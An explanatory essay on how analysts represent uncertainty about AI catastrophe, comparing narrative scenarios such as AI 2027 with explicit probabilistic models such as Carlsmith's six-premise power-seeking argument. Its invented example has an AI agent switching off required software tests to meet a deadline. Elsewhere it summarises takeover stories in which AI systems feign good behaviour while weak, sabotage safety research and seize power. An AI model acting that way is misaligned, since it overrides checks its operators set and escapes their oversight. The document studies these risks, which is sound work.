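# Representing Uncertainty in AI Catastrophe Analysis: Probabilistic Models and Narrative Scenarios

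## What is in dispute when analysts disagree about an AI catastrophe?

Catastrophic AI risk analysis is the study of how advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale, and how likely such harm is. It covers AI-assisted attacks, such as those on computer networks or with biological weapons, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Because no such catastrophe has happened, analysts reason from tests of present systems, smaller incidents, older industries such as nuclear power, and expert judgement. Analysts who know the same evidence often reach very different conclusions.

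Analysts disagree partly about how a catastrophe would happen. One expects criminals to misuse an AI system, while another expects the system to escape its operators. They also disagree about probability, and two analysts who fear the same course of events can differ a hundredfold on how likely it is. They present their views differently too, some by telling one or more stories and others by building a model with a probability on each step.

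### Risk as a table of scenarios

Much of the vocabulary for sorting this out comes from nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each thing that can happen gets one row in a table, with a scenario s, its probability p and a measure x of the damage. The risk is the whole table, which they write as a set of triplets:

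R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, ..., N

Each row is a category, since "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes. Because nobody can list every scenario, Kaplan and Garrick add a row N+1 for those nobody has thought of. They ask the analyst to estimate that row's probability too, from the evidence that no such scenario has occurred so far. That is real evidence for a reactor type that has operated for decades, but it is probably much weaker for AI systems, which developers replace every few months.

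They also reject the common formula "probability times consequence", which treats a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to a 0.001% chance of one that kills a million, because both come to ten expected deaths. Under the triplet definition, these are different risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the definition to AI by combining the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse with the severity of the outcomes.

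### One accident in three forms

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, install software updates on the computers that control its substations. Here is an invented accident as a *narrative scenario*, a described course of events, usually without a stated probability:

> In March the company has four hundred updates waiting, and a manager tells the agent to clear them by Friday. Every update has to run on a test machine for an hour first. On Wednesday the agent turns off the tests because it cannot meet the deadline otherwise. One of the untested updates has a fault. The night engineer sees warnings and assumes a sensor is broken. By morning the fault has reached sixty substations. Two million people lose power for three days, and forty of them die.

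A *scenario set* consists of several narratives that an author builds to span different possible futures. For the same company it might run:

1. The agent switches the test off and a faulty update goes out, but the engineer recognises the fault and stops it at three substations.
2. The engineer misreads the warnings, and the three-day blackout follows.
3. The agent leaves the test on. A criminal steals the agent's password and sends out a malicious update that passes the test, with the same blackout as the result.
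4. The agent leaves the test on and misses the deadline. An attacker gets in through a flaw that one of the waiting updates would have repaired.

An *explicit probabilistic model* contains the events, their dependencies and their probabilities, and the analyst computes the risk from them:

| Step | Probability in one year |
|---|---|
| The agent switches the test off | 0.10 |
| A faulty update goes out, if the test is off | 0.30 |
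| The engineer fails to stop it, if a faulty update is out | 0.20 |

The blackout requires all of these events, so the structure is *conjunctive* and the analyst multiplies the probabilities to get 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6% a year. This scenario is one row of Kaplan and Garrick's table, with forty deaths and three days without power as its consequence, x.

The story describes how the accident could happen, down to the engineer's mistake, which is the sort of detail that makes an accident believable. It doesn't include the author's estimate of the probability, which could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. It is also unclear which details matter, such as whether the agent would have left the test alone if the deadline had been a week later. The author may have picked this story because it is the most likely one, or just because it is easy to tell.

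The set shows that the author takes several outcomes seriously, and that the first and second scenarios differ in how the engineer reads the warnings. It doesn't show how likely the scenarios are relative to each other. Some readers will assume that all four are equally likely, and others will take the first one as the forecast. Readers also can't tell whether the author thinks the list is complete.

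The model includes the likelihoods, and a sceptical reader can change them. But it leaves out the reasoning, including the thief, the unrepaired flaw and the deadline, which may be the main reason for the 0.10. The result also looks more certain than the three guesses it is based on.

Probabilistic models and narrative scenarios overlap in practice, because somebody has to imagine a course of events before anyone can put numbers on it. Touzet and colleagues define *risk modelling* as scenario building together with risk estimation. They argue that analysts need scenarios to get a comprehensive picture and estimates to weigh real trade-offs.

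### Structure, parameters and kinds of uncertainty

*Scenario structure* is the set of events an analysis includes, their order, and how they depend on one another. A *parameter* is a number the model takes as input, such as the 0.20 for the engineer. Two analysts who accept the three steps above may still disagree about that number. If one says 0.20 and the other 0.80, their totals are 0.6% and 2.4% a year, and both can identify that input as the source of the difference.

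A third analyst thinks the thief is the main danger. She puts the yearly chance of a blackout at 0.5% through the stolen password and 0.1% through the switched-off test. Her structure is *disjunctive*, meaning that either route is enough for a blackout, so her total is about 0.6%, the same as the first analyst's. Comparing only the totals would miss that he would pay for a test the agent cannot switch off, while she would pay to protect the password.

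*Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which structure is right, and *parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the inputs once the analyst has chosen a structure. The distinction is slightly blurry, because the first analyst could adopt the larger structure and set the thief's probability to zero, which turns a disagreement about structure into one about a parameter. This only works for events someone has already thought of.

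Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. *Aleatory uncertainty* comes from chance variation in the world, such as which engineer happens to be on duty that night. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge. The company may not know, for example, how often its agent switches off tests under pressure. A thousand trial runs would reduce this uncertainty but leave the duty roster as random as before. Most disagreement among analysts of AI catastrophe is epistemic, whether it concerns structure or parameters. Touzet and colleagues trace the epistemic uncertainty about advanced AI to thin historical data, gaps in risk analysis, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and the way developers make them. An optimisation process fits billions of internal values to data, so even the developers have no full blueprint of the resulting model.

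Kaplan and Garrick drew a related distinction between *frequency*, the outcome of repeated trials (real or imagined), and *probability*, a degree of confidence. They used a lottery to give probability a fixed meaning. A blindfolded person draws one coupon from a basket containing coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that the number will be 632 or lower. A person can have the same confidence about an event that will happen once or never, so it makes sense to assign a probability to an AI catastrophe.

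Risk therefore depends on what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles did not know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, so to him, reaching in was not a risk. They also held, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes, that two rational observers with exactly the same information must arrive at the same probabilities. If so, a lasting disagreement means that the analysts have different information or that somebody is reasoning badly. This is hard to apply to AI because the "information" includes everything a person believes about how institutions, technologies and minds behave, and nobody can state all of that.

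Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research institute RAND, gave a name to situations of this sort. *Deep uncertainty* exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the right conceptual models of how the main driving forces relate to one another;
2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters;
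3. how to value the possible outcomes.

The first two items correspond to structure and parameters. No amount of evidence about substations will settle the third, because the company and a hospital might accept every number in the model and still disagree on how long to delay updates in exchange for a smaller chance of forty deaths.

### How the AI risk literature handles it

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues find the first two conditions in work on catastrophic AI risk, where people contest both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. They say this work typically leaves the uncertainty implicit, in narrative discussion or the exploration of several scenarios, and rarely expresses it in an explicit probabilistic model. They add that most of the work is qualitative, which makes it hard to use for choosing between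 safety measures, setting risk thresholds or comparing policies.

The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and on its authors' later analysis. Several of the eleven authors build quantitative models. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, a non-profit, is the first author of a method that estimates risk scenario by scenario. Krystal Jackson is the first author of another, which uses *Bayesian networks*, diagrams of variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its causes. Their conclusion that there is too little explicit modelling is therefore, to some extent, a claim that their own kind of work is needed. It also comes from their review of the literature and isn't supported by a count of works.

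But they acknowledge that the alternative has weaknesses. Modellers have to choose a structure before they estimate any parameters, and that choice is hard to undo. There is no consensus on which kind of model suits which AI risk, and workshop participants leaned towards keeping several. Estimates also differ between groups of human experts, so one group's number is an uncertain baseline.

### What does "high risk" mean?

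Public statements about AI catastrophe are often even shorter than a story. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in a paper on risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, observes that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives such as "small". The AI researcher Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 with an assessment of this kind. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

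He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems with goals of their own "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one individual against the US military. He was less definite about what he meant by "high". He said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible, and he hoped that governments would bring it down.

Christiano and others have given other figures. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away*, reports Christiano's numbers from September and a judgement by Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Patel (2026) asked Christiano for a number in the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, a week after the lecture. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports a figure from Geoffrey Hinton,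 the neural network pioneer who hosts the lectures.

| Speaker | Event | Period | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September | Catastrophic loss of human control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano, 9 November | AI takeover | 3 years | "high risk" |
| Christiano, 9 November | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | 3 years | "something like a coin flip" |
| Christiano, 16 November | AI takeover | 1 year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
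| Shlegeris, November | AI misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as war | 1 year | "maybe 20%" |
| Hinton, September | Human extinction | None in the quotation | 10% is "not unreasonable" |

Shlegeris's 20% is twice Christiano's 10%, but it covers a wider event, which includes a major war that leaves humans in charge. The two could agree completely about takeover. Hinton's event is narrower. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but he would still call it a takeover, and a terrible outcome, if everyone lived. An analyst who counts only deaths would disagree with him about value, the third item in the definition of deep uncertainty, even if they both assigned the same probabilities.

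The 50% estimate is conditional on full-speed development, so it is not directly comparable to an estimate of overall risk. Someone who accepts it, gives full-speed development a 20% chance and puts the risk at 10% otherwise would estimate the overall risk at 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 18%.

Christiano may have become more worried between September and November. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) lists new evidence that he said had shifted his view, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month. But "more like 10% than 1%" may only indicate the order of magnitude. His September figure of 4% is closer to 10% on a logarithmic scale, where the midpoint is about 3.2%, but closer to 1% on a linear scale, where the midpoint is 5.5%. A reader would need to know which scale he had in mind, and whether he considers "loss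 of human control" and "takeover" the same event.

It is harder to tell how Christiano reached his 10% probability of takeover. He told Patel that there is maybe a one-third chance of superintelligence, AI far better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slows down. These two figures don't give his probability of takeover once superintelligence exists. Dividing 10% by one third, to get 30%, would assume that a takeover requires superintelligence. It would also mix two conditions, because the one third supposes no slowdown and the 10% seems to allow for one. To compare his view of that step with anybody else's, a reader would also need his probability that developers slow down.

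## How do narratives and sets of scenarios convey uncertainty?

Christiano's estimate of about 10% for an AI takeover within a year does not specify how the takeover would happen. His earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) outlines two ways it could happen, without giving a probability for either.

In the first sketch, AI systems become very good at reaching goals that people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to reduce crime, and easier to train one to persuade people than to help them find out what is true. Institutions come to rely on such measures, and people gradually lose the ability to correct for the gap between the measures and what they are meant to track. In the second sketch, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, since such systems have a reason to do well in training. They behave well while they are weak. Then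 a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a chain of failures among automated systems, and humans can't regain control.

Christiano offered both sketches as what would follow if developers fail to make AI systems try to do what people want, so a reader who finds them convincing has learned nothing about how likely that failure is. Other writers added more takeover stories over the next two years, and Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin found it hard to tell how the stories related to each other. Their *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (2021) compares them by how suddenly AI capabilities jump, how many AI systems take over, and what kind of misaligned goals those systems have. Christiano's two sketches both involve many systems and gradual change, so they differ mainly in the goals. The older story of a single AI that leaps ahead of everyone differs from both in speed and number of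 systems. The comparison doesn't estimate how likely each story is, but it helps readers find what two writers disagree about.

### How the authors of *AI 2027* chose their path

The best-known recent narrative, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), is far more detailed. It follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents speed up its own research. By early 2027 the agents have nearly taken over the company's programming, and China narrows OpenBrain's lead by stealing its best model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Staff then find signs that the newest AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, the AIs come to run almost everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly all humans with a biological weapon.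 In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design that happens to work.

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the scenario one period at a time, from the first period, up to mid-2025, through to an ending. They then scrapped that draft and repeated the process.

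Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained how the team chose its events in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). A specific story is less likely to come true than a vague one, but it gives other people something to disagree with, so the team tried to be as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. Always writing down the most likely next event can make a story implausibly uneventful. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any single month is that it doesn't happen, so this rule produces two years without a surprise. The chance of two such years is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%, and it falls to 11% with three independent kinds of surprise, each with a 3% monthly chance. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few strange events, though each one they added would have given critics an easy target.

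The authors aimed for what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as timing, misalignment and the government's role, but they just had to pick something for the details. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs have in the story. A reader can't tell from the plot which events the authors thought most likely and which they just picked.

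The authors wrote the race ending first. They added the other branch partly to work out what success would look like, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They considered the race ending more likely, but two branches presented side by side can easily look equally likely.

While working on the second branch, they tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were not enough to make the AI safe, but they couldn't find one with believable geopolitics. Writing narratives exposes problems like this, which is probably the best argument for using them. An author who has to get from one month to the next notices that OpenBrain would keep the government informed because getting caught hiding something would be worse, that the theft would lead to retaliation, and that a smaller lead leaves less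 time for safety work. The three-step blackout model in the previous section has none of this because nobody in it reacts to anybody else. Still, the failed ending is evidence about what these authors find believable, and somebody with a different view of US-Chinese relations might have managed to write it.

A second narrative can convey structural uncertainty by changing an assumption in the first, though this is a slow way to vary assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind, because the real race looked closer than the one in the organisation's original scenario, *AI 2027*.

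### The forecasts beneath the story

The story has five research supplements, with forecasts of computing power, timelines, the speed of the later takeoff, security and the AIs' goals. For computing power and the goals, it is roughly true that the team made the forecasts first and then wrote the story to illustrate them. But Lifland told AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting.

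The timelines forecast attracted the most detailed criticism, from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, went through the code as well as the text. The simpler of its two methods uses the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human needs, that an AI completes 80% of the time. The research organisation METR had found that this length was growing exponentially. If it starts at H₀ and doubles every T₀ months, then after t months it is

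H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T₀)

The forecasters gave this curve about 40% of their probability and about another 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings then take T₀, 0.9T₀, 0.81T₀ and so on, so infinitely many of them take a finite time, 10T₀. With the forecasters' central value of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes, after 40 months it is about 120 hours on the exponential curve and about 470,000 hours on the superexponential one.

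The starting point hardly matters on the second curve. A Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still put the most likely date for a superhuman coder in mid-2026, with a median of 2035. The 10% was therefore one of the most important inputs, yet the forecasters had fixed it with no uncertainty range. titotal also found two curves that fit METR's data about equally well. By 2030, one reached infinity and the other reached a few months of work. The 11 data points were too few to show which curve was right, so the forecast depended mostly on the choice of curve.

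The forecast also had presentation problems. A widely shared graph of it did not come from the model. The preferred method was to fit a curve to scores on a set of research tasks, but the code used each forecaster's own judgement of the date.

Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, accepted the point about the graph, dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They did not accept that a forecaster should leave out an effect because there is little data on it, since that would mean leaving out AI speeding up AI research. They also thought theirs was the least bad model available. Lifland had already set his own median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes.

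This is a fair defence of forecasting by judgement, but a weaker defence of how the model came across to readers, many of whom probably took the graphs as an independent check on the story. Still, titotal could find these faults only because the authors had published their code, and nobody can audit the committee's vote in the story that way.

### What happened to the forecast after publication

The title of AI 2027 also caused a misunderstanding, because 2027 was the authors' *mode*, the single most likely year, while their *medians*, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. In an invented example, a forecaster might give 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029, 8% to 2030 and the remaining 47% to later years or never. The mode is 2027 and the median falls in 2030, and there is an 80% chance that 2027 is the wrong year.

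When the AI Futures Project published a new model in December 2025, several newspapers compared the mode of its old forecast with the new median-based results, and so reported a larger delay than there had been. In response, the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a history of the two main forecasters' medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

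| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When the two writers began the draft, their dates were 11 years apart. They then wrote one story with one set of dates, so the reader sees none of this disagreement.

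The concrete detail made it possible to check the story against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on a standard programming test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the story predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70–90%. It also noted that, contrary to the story, China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort. Kokotajlo treats this kind of tracking as a forecasting method, in which one writes a detailed trajectory, waits, and adjusts the forecast for how fast events are following it.

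Meanwhile, the forecasts had begun to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the story. Less than three months before, the chance of this had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. All of the authors now expect an AI that outperforms teams of the best human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

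Critics answered within two weeks. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, whereas most people with longer timelines doubt the next step, to AI that is better than experts at everything. They expect data from other fields to be the bottleneck, which METR did not measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the story's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the story's horizon is over 100 times longer than either company observes. Some of this gap must come from comparing tidy test tasks with messy real work, but the objection still matters because an AI that replaces researchers has to do the messy work.

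Over these 19 months the authors' expectations moved away from 2027 and then back to it, while the plot stayed the same. Readers who wanted to know how much the authors believed the plot at a given time, such as January 2026, had to read their blog.

### Official scenario sets

Governments mostly write sets of scenarios rather than a single story. To build a typical set, authors list factors that are both important and uncertain, give each factor a few possible settings, pick some combinations that fit together, and write a narrative for each combination.

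The simplest sets of scenarios vary one factor. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four scenarios that differ in how fast AI progresses, from stalled to accelerated. They cover the range of speeds well, but they distinguish less well between futures that have equally capable AI and different owners, laws or enemies.

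The UK's Government Office for Science, GO-Science, published a richer set in July 2026. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* has five narratives, titled Slow Burn, Open Frontier, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. The web summary, UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, groups them by whether the growth of AI capabilities has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030. It also lists other uncertainties, including these:

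- whether AI stays controllable, and how well malicious actors exploit it
- how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it
- whether AI replaces workers or complements them
- how far countries cooperate

Three settings for capabilities and only two for each of these four factors would give 3 × 2⁴ = 48 combinations. Five narratives cover about a tenth of them. Many of the 48 may make little sense, and a minister can read five narratives but not 48. But a reader of the five can't tell whether a missing combination is impossible, resembles another one, or was left out because nobody had time to write it. Some analysts have a computer generate thousands of scenarios and test policies against them all.

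*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the think tank CFG, shows more of this step. Its two main variables are whether AI-automated research leads to fast or gradual progress, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. It has five scenarios with two endings each, rather than the four scenarios these variables alone would give, because its full framework contains more factors. Each scenario comes with a section on its assumptions, so a reader who rejects an assumption knows which scenario to discount.

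The OECD describes its four scenarios as "plausible", and GO-Science uses the same word, but it covers a wide range of probabilities. A 3% scenario and a 60% scenario are both plausible, and a department choosing between a retraining programme and a cyber-defence centre would want to know which scenario is more likely.

The usual reply is that this objection misunderstands the purpose of scenarios. The UK government's earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* says of its scenarios, "They are not predictions." They are meant to help policymakers find a course of action that works under many conditions, and a policy that fails badly in one of five futures may deserve reconsideration however likely that future is. This is a good defense of official scenarios, though it depends on readers using them as intended. It doesn't apply to *AI 2027*, whose stated goal is predictive accuracy.

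### Why detail makes a story feel more likely

Readers may attach probabilities to a story anyway, and psychologists have found that they do it badly. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general, P(A and B) is never greater than P(A). Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the *conjunction fallacy*.

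Some critics reply that people hear "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments avoids this problem and is closer to AI forecasting. In 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. No analyst contradicted himself, because each saw only one question. But adding a cause made the suspension seem more than three times as likely, even though the first question already included suspensions that followed an invasion.

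A detailed AI scenario does the same thing on a larger scale. The leaked memo, the vote and the stolen weights each give the reader a reason to expect the next event, but each also makes the exact story less probable, because an explicit model would multiply by another probability below one. If someone gives an AI takeover by 2030 a 20% chance, and accepts Lifland's estimate of a 10–20% chance that the AIs would have the scenario's particular goals given a takeover, the chance of a takeover by AIs with those goals is 2–4%, before accounting for any other detail.

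A sceptic can make the opposite mistake and dismiss the whole danger because the biological weapon seems far-fetched, when the weapon is only one way the story could end. Lifland thinks the outcome is overdetermined once misaligned AIs are running everything, so removing the weapon would barely change his estimate. Whether he is right depends on how many other routes lead to that outcome, which a single narrative can't show.

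A set of scenarios helps here, but people are bad at noticing what is missing from a list. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram with several major branches removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose only to 14%. Readers of a few AI scenarios are likely to underestimate the probability of outcomes the scenarios leave out in the same way.

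Wording can reduce at least the first problem. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of Tversky and Kahneman's respondents committed the fallacy when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description. A writer of AI scenarios could ask readers to imagine 100 futures and estimate in how many the AI escapes control, and in how many of those it uses a biological weapon.

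### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate scientists have already argued about whether scenario writers should supply the probabilities themselves. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, based on four storylines about population, economic growth and technology. It described the scenarios as equally sound and declined to give them probabilities. In its next assessment, the IPCC combined them with climate models and projected that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100.

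In *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that a government deciding how much to spend on avoiding 5.8 °C of warming needs to know whether that outcome is likely or remote. If experts don't give probabilities, he argued, users will make up their own with less knowledge. Many would take "equally sound" scenarios to be equally likely, and might then assume that every temperature in the range was equally likely too. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first, because the top of the range requires both the highest emissions and a very sensitive climate. With three equally likely emission levels and three equally likely sensitivities, independent of each other, the worst combination has a probability of one ninth. Schneider's own calculations also showed that the chance of passing a dangerous threshold depended heavily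 on which scenarios and climate models he used.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and that the twenty-first century can't be repeated. Social and economic variables also depend on each other, so an analyst can't freely combine low birth rates with high infant mortality, or zero economic growth with rapid technical change. They feared that subjective probabilities would hide the uncertainty behind spurious expert opinion.

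The argument from repeated experiments is weak if probability can also mean a degree of confidence, as it did for Kaplan and Garrick. Dependence between the factors is a good reason not to multiply their probabilities as if they were independent, but an analyst can still give a probability to each consistent combination. The worry about spurious expertise is harder to answer, because nobody had a track record of forecasting emissions a century ahead, and a published probability of 15% would have looked like a measurement.

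Schneider was soon proved right that others would assign their own probabilities to the scenarios. *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming* (Wigley and Raper, 2001), published in the same month as the reply, treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and obtained a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9 °C.

The larger problem came with the next generation of scenarios, about a decade later. The highest of the four, RCP8.5, described an unusually high-emission future without climate policy, but many researchers and journalists called it "business as usual" and presented its effects as what would happen if governments did nothing more. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) criticised this in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading*, noting that RCP8.5 assumed coal use would grow more than fivefold by 2100 and that existing policies pointed to about 3 °C of warming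 instead of nearly 5 °C. They asked scenario developers to say how likely each scenario was. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO₂ emissions*, arguing that it matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1% and remained useful up to mid-century.

Probabilities might not have prevented the confusion. Climate modellers had a technical reason to prefer RCP8.5, because a strong warming signal is easier to separate from natural variation, and some users would have ignored a low probability next to a dramatic map. But without probabilities or even a ranking, readers could not easily tell that the most studied scenario was unlikely. Similarly, newspapers mistook the most likely year in *AI 2027* for a confident forecast.

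Current practice in climate science lies between the two positions. The IPCC's 2021 report gave its scenarios no numerical probabilities, but noted that the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5 was considered low in light of recent developments in the energy sector. For the next round of climate-model runs, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7* (van Vuuren et al., 2025) describes the highest emission levels of the previous round as implausible and sets a lower top scenario, citing the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. An AI scenario set could include the same kind of verbal judgement, with the evidence for it, even if its authors can't agree on a single number.

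## How does an explicit model turn an argument into a probability?

To give a scenario a probability, as Schneider wanted for emissions, an analyst can break it into steps and estimate the probability of each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) does this for the scenario in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity. Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, set out the argument as six premises about the world before 2070.

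| Premise | Probability, if all the premises above it are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
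| Some deployed systems do seek power this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

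Carlsmith gives reasons for each number, some much fuller than others. He gives only a 40% chance that safe systems will be hard to build, because a system with imperfect goals only has to behave well in the situations it actually encounters, and he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment. He also gives a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would escalate to humanity's total loss of power, because the gap is very large (a trillion dollars is about six Hurricane Katrinas). He admits that he hasn't thought much about the 95%.

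### Why each number depends on the earlier ones

The multiplication follows the chain rule of probability, in which the bar means "given":

P(A₁ and A₂ and ... and A₆) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × ... × P(A₆ | A₁, ..., A₅)

Carlsmith's 65% for a trillion dollars of damage therefore applies only if the systems are feasible, people have strong reasons to build them, and safe ones are much harder to build. Under those conditions, developers are probably already building dangerous systems that somebody will want to deploy, so the damage is much more likely than it looks from today. His probability that all three conditions hold and the damage occurs by 2070 is 13.5%.

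Multiplying the numbers in the last column instead would count the same doubts again at every step and give 0.0026%, which is nearly 2,000 times too low.

Milder versions of this mistake are hard to avoid. Carlsmith warns that people may not fully imagine having learned that the earlier premises are true, so some of their doubt about those premises also lowers their later estimates. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list tends to produce a lower final probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%.

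As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't affect the result, because he was used to thinking in six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

The total is also a lower bound, even for this kind of catastrophe. For example, somebody might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives in the second premise. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Reviewers of the report gave very different numbers for the same premises, and some critics rejected the framing.

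In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so a reader can't tell which premises he changed his mind about. Doubling the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems would alone raise the total to 10.3%, while being certain of the first premise would raise it only to 7.9%.

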